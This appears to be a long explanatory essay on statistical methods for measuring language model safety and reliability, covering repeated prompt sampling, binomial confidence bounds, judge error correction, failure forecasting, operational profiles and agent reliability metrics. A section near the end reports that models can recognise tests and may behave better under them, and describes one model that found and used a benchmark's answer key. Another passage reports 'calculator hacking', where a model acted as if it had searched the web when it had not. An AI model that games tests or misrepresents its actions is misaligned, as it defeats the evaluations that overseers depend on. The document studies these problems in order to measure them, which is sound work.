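Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, proposed Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing (APST). APST is modeled on stress testing in electronics, where engineers use heat, vibration or high voltage to make weak components fail sooner. The tester sends a model the same prompt many times and counts the unsafe responses. The main stress is the model's temperature setting. At 0 the model always picks the most likely next word, and at higher settings it picks unlikely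 words more often.

### Results for four models

The prompts came from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark whose risk categories, such as fraud, privacy and weapons, are based on regulations and policies. The paper reports about 225 prompts. A longer version, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), lists 90, five from each of 18 categories, and its response counts match 90.

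Broadwater tested GPT-4o and three smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. Broadwater imitated an ordinary benchmark by having each model answer every prompt three times at temperature 0. The repeated test used the same prompts, with 100 responses at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

GPT-4o mini judged the responses. A response failed if it was harmful or incoherent, or if it did not explicitly refuse a harmful request. The table compares two models that looked almost equally safe on the three-response test.

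| Temperature 0 | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3N E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score, 3 responses per prompt (maximum 1) | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| Failures, 100 responses per prompt | 7.8% | 19.5% |
| Harmful | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| No explicit refusal | 0.5% | 14.1% |
| Incoherent | 6.1% | 0.0% |

Gemma failed 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS. The ratio is about 4 if only harmful responses count as failures, and about 11 if missing refusals count too. Most of Gemma's failures were missing refusals, which include responses that suggest a safer alternative without saying no. A company that accepts such responses would get a much lower failure rate for Gemma.

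Broadwater concludes that the three-response test hid the difference, but the number of responses can't be the whole explanation, because taking more samples doesn't in itself raise the average failure rate. At a true rate of 5 percent, three responses to each of 90 prompts should produce 13 or 14 failures out of 270, or about 5 percent.

The benchmark gives 1 point for a safe response, 0.5 for a missing refusal and 0 for any other failure. Applying this scoring to the 100-response results gives 0.92 for GPT-OSS and 0.88 for Gemma, well below their original scores. Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance, so something else probably differed between the two tests, perhaps the judging. The three-response test did detect some differences between models. In the shorter paper, one model failed 31.9 percent of the time on that test, compared with roughly 7 to 11 percent for the others.

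Repetition helps find prompts that fail only occasionally. For every model, fewer prompts had a perfect record after 100 responses than after three. But if the tester only wants an average failure rate, asking 9,000 different prompts once each would give a more precise estimate than asking 90 prompts 100 times each.

Raising the temperature did not consistently increase failures. In a preliminary test on Gemma, the failure rate rose from 5.5 percent at temperature 0 to 7.6 percent at 1.0. In the main comparison, the failure rates of three models changed little, while GPT-OSS's fell from about 8 percent at temperature 0 to 3 percent at 0.8. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most likely word and can get stuck repeating itself, which might explain some of GPT-OSS's incoherent responses at that setting. A tester can't assume that a model that passes at a high temperature will also pass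 at a low one.

### The binomial model

If each response has probability p of failing, independently of the others, then n responses are all safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, as with a run of tasks. If p is 5 percent, three responses are all safe 86 percent of the time (0.95³), but 100 responses are all safe only 0.6 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰).

Under the binomial distribution, the probability of exactly k failures in n responses is C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where p is the failure rate and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k responses fail. The natural estimate of p is k/n, so five failures in 100 responses suggest a rate of 5 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval is still wide, from 1.6 to 11.3 percent.

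If none of the n responses fails, the observed failure rate k/n is zero, but the true rate p may be higher. The tester can find the highest value of p that would still produce no failures 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives this 95 percent upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For more than about 30 responses, it is close to 3/n.

| Responses, all safe | Chance of this if the true rate is 5% | Chance of this if the true rate is 0.1% | 95% upper bound on the rate |
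|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 99.7% | 63% |
| 20 | 36% | 98% | 14% |
| 50 | 8% | 95% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 90% | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | Almost zero | 5% | 0.1% |

A failure rate of 0.1 percent means ten failures on average over 10,000 uses, and usually between 4 and 17. The chance of no failures in all 10,000 is about 1 in 22,000. Yet a tester who takes 100 samples will see no failures 90 percent of the time. The same result is also compatible with a rate of 3 percent, or about 300 failures in 10,000 uses.

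Larger samples can be cheap enough that cost is no reason to stop at three responses when testing small models. Broadwater estimates that 50 responses to each of 225 prompts would cost $0.95 per model, including the judging. At that price, 3,000 responses to each of 90 prompts would cost about $23, though the total would be higher for more expensive models.

### Testing the assumptions

The formula treats every response as an independent trial, but at temperature 0 many responses may be copies. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, using four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that set the starting point for the random choices). At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 73.4 percent of prompts, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6 percent. Responses to the other prompts still varied, probably because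 of small rounding differences in the hardware.

Responses may also be correlated because they share a server or arrive during the same temporary fault. Suppose a tester runs ten sessions of ten prompts, and every response within a session is the same. If all 100 responses are safe, they count as only ten independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 26 percent instead of 3. Broadwater acknowledges that correlation would make the estimates look more certain than they are. Spreading the test over several days and servers would help.

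Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 percent of Larsen's prompts received more than one label (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) across all 20 combinations of temperature and seed. Counting partial compliance as refusal reduced the average from 24.9 to 11.4 percent, so more than half of the inconsistent prompts varied only between refusal and partial compliance.

A single Llama response at temperature 0 matched the majority label of five responses 98.7 percent of the time, compared with 90.3 percent at temperature 1.0. One response at temperature 0 can therefore often show what a model usually does, but not how frequently it does something else, because a majority label doesn't count the exceptions.

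Some of the apparent variation comes from the judge. Larsen found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, the judging model, sometimes gave different labels to identical responses. Among prompts whose five temperature-0 responses were all identical, this happened for 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5 and 1 of 643 with Llama. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) also reports that failure rates after 100 repetitions depended heavily on the evaluation method.

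A judge's mistakes distort the measured failure rate more when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails on 10 of 10,000 responses. A judge that catches 90 percent of failures and wrongly flags 1 percent of safe responses would find nine of the ten and add about 100 false alarms. The measured rate would be 1.1 percent, eleven times the true rate.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction that uses a set of responses with known correct labels. In terms of failures, it is:

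True rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (1.09 − 1) ÷ (90 − 1), or 0.1 percent. But if the judge's false-alarm rate were actually 1.1 percent and the tester used 1 percent, the corrected failure rate would be 0.2 percent, twice the true value. The confidence interval therefore has to include uncertainty about the judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that when two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can rank the worse one higher. For APST, Broadwater checked 100 of 72,620 judgements by hand, too few to measure a false-alarm rate of around 1 percent accurately. For very rare failures, a person could review every flagged response, but would also need to check a sample of the unflagged ones for missed failures.

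The binomial model also assumes that p stays fixed, but companies change their systems after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. These rates typically varied more while one model was deployed than they changed from one model to the next. Updates to the model's written instructions may explain part of this. An upper bound from a test in March may not hold in June, even if the product's name is the same.

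Results for one prompt may not apply to others. If 100 prompts have an average failure rate of 5 percent, each might fail 5 percent of the time, or five might fail every time and the rest never. After 100 repetitions of each prompt, nearly all of them would have failed at least once in the first case, but only five in the second. Broadwater's failures on the three-response test were concentrated in a small number of prompts.

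The 9,000 responses per model therefore provide less evidence about new prompts than 9,000 independent responses would. With independent responses, the margin of error on Gemma's 19.5 percent would be about 0.8 percentage points. In the extreme case where each prompt either always or never fails, the responses amount to only 90 trials, and the margin is about 8 points.

Broadwater multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses and gets about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma. That would be right only if all users sent prompts like those in the test. If only one query in 1,000 were of this kind, the same failure rate would give about 20 failures from such queries per 100,000 total queries. A realistic forecast has to weight prompts by how often people send them.

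### Forecasting rare failures

Researchers have tried to forecast failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimated how many prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards would cause a safety failure at least once if repeated. They assumed that the probability of failure varies between prompts according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1.

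For large numbers of attempts, their forecast is:

Share still safe after N attempts = share still safe after n attempts × (n/N)^α

The exponent α comes from fitting the curve to the test results. It is small when many prompts have failure probabilities close to zero. Suppose 60 percent of prompts are still safe after 100 attempts and α is 0.4. After 1,000 attempts, the forecast share still safe is 0.6 × 0.1^0.4, or about 24 percent. In the experiments, forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on results from 100 had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

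A deployed model also receives many prompts that were not in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how risky the worst of these would be. They estimated the probability p of a harmful response to each test prompt, then fitted a straight line to the ten riskiest prompts and extended it to larger numbers of prompts. A straight line fits because, among the riskiest prompts, −log p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

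Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 typically fails 0.1 percent of the time, and the riskiest in 1,000 fails 1 percent of the time. With natural logarithms, −log p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or by one third. Reducing it by another third gives 3.1, or a failure probability of about 4.6 percent for the riskiest prompt in 10,000, and repeating the step gives 13 percent for the riskiest in 100,000. Developers can thus use a small test to predict failure rates far higher than that of any prompt they tested.

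Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts on several Claude models, using automatically generated requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Of these forecasts, 72 percent were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34 percent were too low. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of ten.

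An error of that size could change a decision about whether to release a model. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful response. The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, so a new kind of request could make the forecast wrong.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI reduced that problem by using real conversations. They took conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next response, which another model then checked for misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

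Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is limited evidence of accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are consistently much more common than others, and a forecast can get a high correlation just by reproducing that pattern.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared their simulation with a baseline that assumed each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation was closer for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not better on average. It did better on the large changes that a developer would most want to know about, and was closer for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

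The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", where the model used a web browser as a calculator but behaved as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of this error came from differences between the test environment and the real product. Even a large sample of real conversations can give a poor forecast if the model's tools work differently in the test.

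Outsiders can use a version of this method without OpenAI's private data. The researchers repeated it with 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations.

Simulation can still miss very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a test of 1 million has about a 10 percent chance of including one. If a test of that size finds no failures, the upper bound is about three per million conversations, so 10 million conversations could still produce around 30. Williams and colleagues suggest including more high-risk conversations and then correcting for their higher share. But if a new tool makes a new kind of failure possible, old conversations may contain nothing that would trigger it.

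## Reliability for a particular mix of users

Software engineers have for decades treated reliability as a property of a program together with its users. If two people run the same program, and only one often enters the inputs it mishandles, the program is less reliable for that person. Zhao argues that testers should treat the reliability of language models the same way, which requires weighting prompts by how often people send them.

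### Frequency times failure

The operational profile gives the share of use that each task makes up. The chance that the next task fails is then:

Failure probability = the sum, over all tasks x, of P(x) × F(x)

P(x) is the share of use that goes to task x. F(x) is 1 if the system fails on that task and 0 if it succeeds. For a language model, whose answers can vary from run to run, F(x) can be the probability of failing on x. Engineers who test safety systems for industrial plants count only dangerous failures in F and call the result the probability of dangerous failure on demand.

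In the Rufus audit, the chatbot failed on 6 percent of product questions with a verb and 69 percent of those without one. If those rates held in everyday use, the same chatbot would fail about 12 percent of the time for a shopper who left out the verb in one question out of ten, and nearly 38 percent of the time for a shopper who left it out in half of them.

Both shoppers may be asking about the same thing, such as washing instructions, and differ only in how they word it. Zhao therefore adds a second layer to the profile, which records how often a group of users words a task in each way. A language model needs this layer because its answers can change with the wording, whereas a pocket calculator can treat "17+25" the same with or without spaces. Zhao cites research by Sclar and colleagues in which changing only the format of a prompt moved one Llama 2 model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage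 points. That result doesn't show how often users would see a failure, because nobody measured how often they use each format.

### How HIP-LLM estimates reliability

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues built a statistical method around the operational profile and called it HIP-LLM, short for hierarchical imprecise probability. The assessor works up from narrow kinds of task to the whole model:

1. Divide the tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and divide each domain into subdomains, such as two kinds of reading question.
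2. Test the model on each subdomain and count the correct answers.
3. Estimate the success rate for each subdomain, using the results from the rest of its domain as well as its own.
4. Average the subdomains, weighted by how often users bring each kind of task, to get a rate for the domain. Average the domains in the same way to get a rate for the model.
5. Repeat the calculation under a range of starting assumptions, and report the range of results.

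Statisticians call the third step partial pooling. Suppose the average success rate in a domain is 85 percent, and the assessor gives that average the same weight as 30 test results. If the model gets 6 out of 10 right on a new kind of question, the estimate is (6 + 0.85 × 30) ÷ (10 + 30), or about 79 percent. If it gets 600 out of 1,000 right, the estimate is about 61 percent, because the new results far outweigh the average. In the full method, the test data also help set the average and its weight. HIP-LLM doesn't pool results across domains, on the assumption that a model's performance in coding is of little use in predicting its performance in law.

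The starting assumptions in the fifth step are prior probabilities, which express what the assessor believes before seeing any results. Experts may reasonably disagree about these, so HIP-LLM accepts a range of priors. The paper illustrates this with a coin that lands heads three times in ten. An assessor who starts with a mild belief that the coin is fair would estimate a 36 percent chance of heads. For a set of priors, the paper gives a range of 31 to 38 percent, but the priors it lists produce 29 to 43 percent. With thousands of tosses, the range would almost disappear.

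The researchers also compared HIP-LLM with three simpler methods on simulated data with a known success rate of 58.6 percent. All the methods came within two percentage points of that rate, and HIP-LLM was not consistently the closest. Its main benefit is showing how much the estimate depends on the assessor's assumptions.

### GPT-4o on two reading tests

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on reading questions. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about short passages, GPT-4o got 90.9 percent right and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 90.0 percent. On RACE-H, which has multiple-choice questions from high-school reading exams, GPT-4o got 55.2 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 84.0 percent.

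If 80 percent of a user's tasks are like BoolQ and 20 percent are like RACE-H, GPT-4o's success rate for that user is 0.8 × 90.9 + 0.2 × 55.2, or 83.8 percent. If the tasks are independent, the chance of completing ten tasks without a failure is 0.838¹⁰, or about 17 percent. The table compares this user with one who has the opposite mix.

| Share of BoolQ / RACE-H tasks | GPT-4o, next task | GPT-4o, ten tasks | Sonnet 4.5, next task | Sonnet 4.5, ten tasks |
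|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 83.8% | 17% | 88.8% | 30% |
| 20 / 80 | 62.3% | 0.9% | 85.2% | 20% |

GPT-4o is about 19 times as likely to complete ten tasks for the first user as for the second. A simple average of its two test scores, 73 percent, would describe neither user. The mix of users matters much less for Sonnet 4.5 because its two scores are closer together.

These mixes are illustrative. The paper used RACE-H shares of 10, 51.7 and 90 percent, none of them measured from real use. The full model would also put a range around each figure in the table to account for the limited number of test questions and the choice of priors.

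GPT-4o's RACE-H score is suspiciously low. The smaller GPT-4o mini scored 82.0 percent on the same test, and the paper's discussion ranks GPT-4o second of four models overall, although its test scores would put it last. An error in marking or reporting might explain this. The arithmetic would work the same way for any model with one strong and one weak score.

### Finding faults and accepting a system

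Zhao compares two purposes of testing to driving lessons and a driving exam. In lessons, the instructor has the learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly. The examiner follows a set procedure that resembles ordinary driving and decides whether the learner passes. CheckList and Morpheus are closer to the lessons, since testers use them to look for faults that developers can fix. In an acceptance test, which corresponds to the exam, the tester samples tasks in the proportions that users bring them and checks whether the failure rate is low enough.

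The number of faults is a poor guide to the failure rate. Zhao cites a 1984 study by E. N. Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running, on average. People could still come across such faults if thousands of copies were in use. Removing 100 of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year on each copy (100 ÷ 5,000). Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2, ten times as many.

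The bugs practitioners found in the CheckList trial could have been of either kind. The practitioners rated how serious each bug was, but the tests could not measure how often users would run into it.

A fault may be worth fixing even if it rarely causes a failure, because that failure may be catastrophic. In Zhao's billing-chatbot example, the tester therefore grades failures by severity and sets the limit for serious ones, such as disclosing private account details or falsely telling a customer that a dispute is resolved.

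One set of tests can both estimate the overall failure rate and reveal problems to fix, if the tester corrects for including extra difficult cases. Suppose 95 percent of a billing chatbot's conversations are routine and 5 percent involve disputed refunds, and the tester runs 500 of each. The chatbot fails in 5 routine conversations and 100 refund disputes. The raw failure rate is 10.5 percent, but with each kind weighted by its share of use it is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20, or about 2 percent. The 100 failures also give developers many examples to use in fixing the refund problem. But if the test included no conversations in Spanish, reweighting could not show how often the chatbot fails in that language.

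### The dispute with worst-case testing

DOCTOR's worst-case score counts a message as a failure if any tested variant of it breaks the system, regardless of how many customers, if any, would type that variant. From the operational point of view, a worst case without frequencies is not a reliability claim, because it doesn't measure how often a company's customers will have a problem. A company trying to maximise its worst-case score might spend months on failures as rare as 5,000-year faults.

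Supporters of worst-case testing can reply that a weighted average may hide a high failure rate in a small group. Suppose Zhao's billing chatbot fails seriously in 40 percent of conversations with a group that makes up 2 percent of use, and in 1 percent of all other conversations. The overall rate is about 1.8 percent, so in a large enough test the upper confidence bound would fall below the 2.5 percent limit and the chatbot would pass.

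Testers also seldom know the frequencies, especially for small groups. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no usage data, so they set HIP-LLM's weights mostly from the sizes of the benchmark datasets. These weights treat 85 percent of use as reasoning and 15 percent as coding, but they aren't based on how people use chatbots. The researchers acknowledge this and treat estimating real usage profiles as a separate problem.

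Some researchers on the operational side accept the objection about small groups. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, warn that a profile for a whole population can hide large differences between users. They compare this to self-driving cars, where fleet averages have hidden safety-critical differences between vehicles. Zhao also accepts worst-case reasoning for security, because an attacker will choose whatever input works, however rare in ordinary use.

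The two approaches are closely related, because the worst case is the lowest overall success rate possible when the tester knows nothing about how often each task occurs. With no information about the mix of reading tasks, a tester could say only that GPT-4o's success rate was between 55.2 and 90.9 percent. If usage records showed that tasks like RACE-H made up between 20 and 40 percent of use, the range would narrow to between 76.6 and 83.8 percent. Zhao recommends reporting a range like this when testers can't justify precise frequencies.

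DOCTOR's worst-case score already combines the two. It uses the worst-case wording of each message, then averages over the messages with equal weight, which assumes they occur equally often.

### A separate profile for each group

Testers could answer both objections by giving each group its own profile and requiring the system to pass for every group. The billing chatbot would then fail, because the 40 percent failure rate would no longer be averaged with other groups' results. Each group's result would still describe how often its members have a problem. If testers didn't know how often a group uses each wording, they could take the worst result over a range of plausible frequencies.

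Separate profiles also give better predictions for long runs of tasks. Suppose half of GPT-4o's users have the 80/20 mix of reading tasks and half have the 20/80 mix. A tester who merged them into one profile would calculate a success rate of 73 percent and a 4 percent chance of ten successes in a row. The actual average chance is 9 percent, because half the users have a 17 percent chance and the others have less than 1 percent.

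The company would need to know which tasks each group brings and how its members word them. Chat records contain the tasks and wording, but usually not the user's dialect, disability or first language. Guessing these would raise the same problem as in the violence detector, which had to infer whether a speaker belonged to the group a slur refers to. Volunteers could provide these details and share their conversations, but they might not be typical of their group.

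Each group also needs enough tests. For the upper bound on a group's rate of serious failures to fall below 2.5 percent, a tester needs at least 119 independent conversations from that group with no serious failures. If the group makes up 2 percent of use, a random sample would need about 6,000 conversations to include that many from it, so sampling the group directly takes far fewer.

Even 119 conversations is a bare minimum, because a chatbot with a true failure rate of 1 percent, well within the limit, would have only a 30 percent chance of completing them without a failure. With 500 conversations per group, the tester could allow up to six failures, and the same chatbot would pass about three times in four.

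Zhao suggests partial pooling to steady the estimates for small groups, but this could bring back the problem that separate profiles are supposed to solve. Suppose the chatbot fails in 4 of 10 conversations with a small group, and the average failure rate across groups is 1 percent. If the assessor gives that average the weight of 100 conversations, the estimate for the small group is (4 + 1) ÷ 110, or about 4.5 percent. With a weight of 30, it is about 11 percent. A full hierarchical model would reduce the weight if there were evidence that groups differ widely, but a handful of groups provides little such evidence. Testers should also report the unpooled result, and collect more data when it is far from the pooled one.

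The groups may also disagree about what counts as a failure. Zhao cites PRISM, a dataset that documents how people's preferences and judgements about chatbot answers vary across cultures. If all the raters come from one group, a separate profile for another group would still be based on the wrong standard.

### Unknown profiles, long conversations and new versions

An operational profile can be wrong even if it comes from complete usage records, because people change what they ask in response to the answers. If shoppers in one group ask Rufus for washing instructions and keep getting links to other jackets, they may stop asking. The records would then contain few such questions from that group, and the weighted failure rate would fall even though the software had not improved.

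Long conversations cause a different problem, because the tasks in them may not be independent. In their 2026 experiments, Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 benchmark questions in long, continuous conversations. They fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a conversation moves between unseen states with different success rates. For Claude's answers to reading questions, they used three states, with success rates of 95, 66 and 16 percent. The estimated chance of staying in the same state from one question to the next was between 94 and 98 percent, so failures would come in clusters.

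The researchers also simulated data with clustered failures. A method that assumed failures were independent gave an interval 0.024 wide for the success rate, while the hidden Markov model gave one 0.162 wide. They conclude that this assumption can make assessors overconfident.

That is a sound general warning, but the experiments support it only weakly. In the simulation, the independent method's estimate was off by 0.0075, so its narrow interval probably still contained the true value. The hidden Markov model gave a wide interval, 0.146, even for simulated data without clusters. When the researchers fully shuffled Claude's reading results, which should have broken up any clusters, the interval widened slightly, from 0.218 to 0.228. Much of the extra width therefore seems to come from the model rather than the conversations.

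Clustering can also make a run of successes more likely than the independence formula predicts. With a 90 percent success rate, the chance of ten independent successes is 35 percent. If instead all ten responses fail for one user in ten and succeed for everyone else, the success rate is still 90 percent, but 90 percent of users have no failures.

A new version of the system can make all of this evidence out of date. Zhao cites 2023 research by Chen and colleagues, who found large differences between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. More recently, OpenAI measured shifts while a single model was deployed, which suggests that the problem persists.

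Zhao recommends that a reliability claim include the exact version tested, a review date and a list of the changes that would require a new test. That list should also include changes in the users or the marking scheme. If a company expands into a country where people use the software for different tasks, the old failure rate may no longer apply, even if the software is identical.

### Models that recognise a test

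The failure formula assumes that a system fails on a task as often in use as it did in the test. This assumption may not hold if a language model can distinguish testing from use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models by asking each one whether a given transcript came from a test. It used 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored highest among that company's models.

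These scores show what models can do when asked, not how often they raise the possibility of a test unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that, according to *the Claude Opus 4.7 system card*, the model mentioned being tested in roughly 9 percent of transcripts from one safety evaluation. In a different setting, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found rates below 5 percent in every condition for 11 of 15 models. Both figures could underestimate how often models recognise a test, because a model may do so without writing it down.

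The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Abdelnabi and Salem adjusted the internal signals that models use to recognise tests. Safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed statements about being tested in the written reasoning of several open models. These edits had at most a small effect on the models' answers.

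*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, because the model appeared to recognise the test.

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a larger test won't correct the error. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of real conversations but only 1 percent of those it recognises as tests, and it recognises three quarters of them. The test would show a rate of 2 percent instead of 5, and extra conversations would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure. Cheating can also cause this error. *The Evaluation Differential* describes a model that guessed which benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it.

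This probably threatens tests of misbehaviour more than tests of whether a chatbot can find washing instructions, where a model is less likely to behave differently. For both kinds of test, the company can compare the predicted failure rate for each group with the rate in a sample of its real conversations after release. A large gap would show that the prediction was wrong, but not why, because differences between the test environment and the real product can also cause a gap, as they did in OpenAI's "calculator hacking" forecast.

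## Twelve reliability measures for AI agents

Operational profiles are hard to write for chatbots, and Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that nobody can yet write one for an AI agent, a language model that acts through tools. An agent can search the web, run code, change a flight booking or delete a file, and it may come across web pages and software that its developers never listed. Failure is also harder to define, because an agent can reach the right result unsafely, for example by cancelling the correct booking without checking who asked.

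The Princeton University researchers therefore score twelve aspects of an agent's behaviour that testers can already measure, rather than estimate a probability of failure. These aspects fall into four groups drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

| Group | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail |
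| | Action mix | Whether attempts use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Action order | Whether attempts take the actions in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether attempts cost about the same time and money |
| Robustness | Faults | Whether accuracy holds up when tools break down |
| | Environment | Whether accuracy holds up when data formats change |
| | Prompt | Whether accuracy holds up when the instructions have new wording |
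| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | How often the agent keeps to a list of rules |
| | Harm severity | How bad the violations are |

### The tasks and the models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA is a set of questions that require web searches, code or attached files, each with one short correct answer. People typically get over 90 percent of them right. The researchers used GAIA's validation set of 165 questions. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline, talks to a simulated customer and changes a database. It succeeds only if the database ends up exactly as it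 should. They used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

The researchers planned five attempts at each task under normal conditions. They then repeated the tasks with five rewordings of the instructions, simulated tool faults, and altered data formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They used GPT-4o to check the records for broken rules.

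The researchers set the temperature to 0 to remove deliberate randomness, but users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Those models ran at their default settings, which alone may make their results vary more.

### Consistency

If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the task's outcome consistency is:

Outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

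Each task's score is based on the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This variance is largest, at 0.25, when half the attempts succeed. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the task's score, (2p − 1)². The agent's score is the average over all tasks.

| Successes in five attempts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
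| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 |

An agent that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score on that task. Rabanser and colleagues defend this because a company can work around steady failure. If an agent with 60 percent accuracy always fails on the same kinds of task, the company can give those tasks to people. If it has a 40 percent chance of failing on every task, the company can't tell which ones to reassign. This is a good reason to measure consistency, but a buyer can learn very little from the score without also knowing the agent's accuracy.

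With few attempts, the score is also too high for erratic agents. An agent that succeeded at random half the time should score 0, but it would average 0.2 with five attempts and 0.33 with three, because sometimes all the attempts happen to agree.

The preprint's consistency formula had a mistake that four readers reported. A task scored zero if even one of its five results differed from the other four, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the dashboard that accompanies the paper. Comparisons that use the preprint's consistency scores are therefore out of date.

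Two more measures compare the steps an agent takes on different attempts at the same task. Suppose it searches, reads, then books a flight on one attempt, and reads, searches, then books on the next. The mix of actions is identical, so the action-mix score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other requires substituting two of the three steps, so the action-order score is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. Agents in the study generally scored higher on mix than on order. Differences in order matter more to an auditor who has to reconstruct what happened than to a customer who gets the right flight either way.

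The resource consistency score is e^(−x), where x is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean across the resources used, such as time and money. If the standard deviation is typically half the mean, x is 0.5 and the score is about 0.61.

### Robustness

All three robustness measures compare accuracy under changed conditions with accuracy under normal ones. For rewording, the formula is:

Prompt robustness = accuracy on reworded instructions ÷ accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1

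An agent that drops from 80 to 72 percent scores 0.90, and so does one that drops from 20 to 18. Because the formula compares two averages, changes in opposite directions cancel out. An agent that solved one half of the tasks only in their original wording and the other half only after rewording would score a perfect 1, but its worst-case score under DOCTOR would be zero.

GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, which imitate hurried typing. One GAIA-style example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version begins "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right?" and then asks about Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. Some reworded tasks may therefore be easier than the originals, and gains on those would hide losses on others.

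For the environment test, the researchers changed formats but not content, for example giving a departure time as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". For the fault test, they gave each tool call a 20 percent chance of failing, mostly through timeouts and server errors.

In the procedure the paper describes, the testing software itself retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 percent chance of recovery. A fault therefore reaches the agent on only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 of calls, or about 2 percent. Over a task with ten calls, the agent would have about an 81 percent chance of never seeing one.

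### Predictability

To calculate calibration, the tester groups tasks by the agent's stated confidence:

Calibration = 1 − the average gap between confidence and success rate, weighted by the number of tasks in each group

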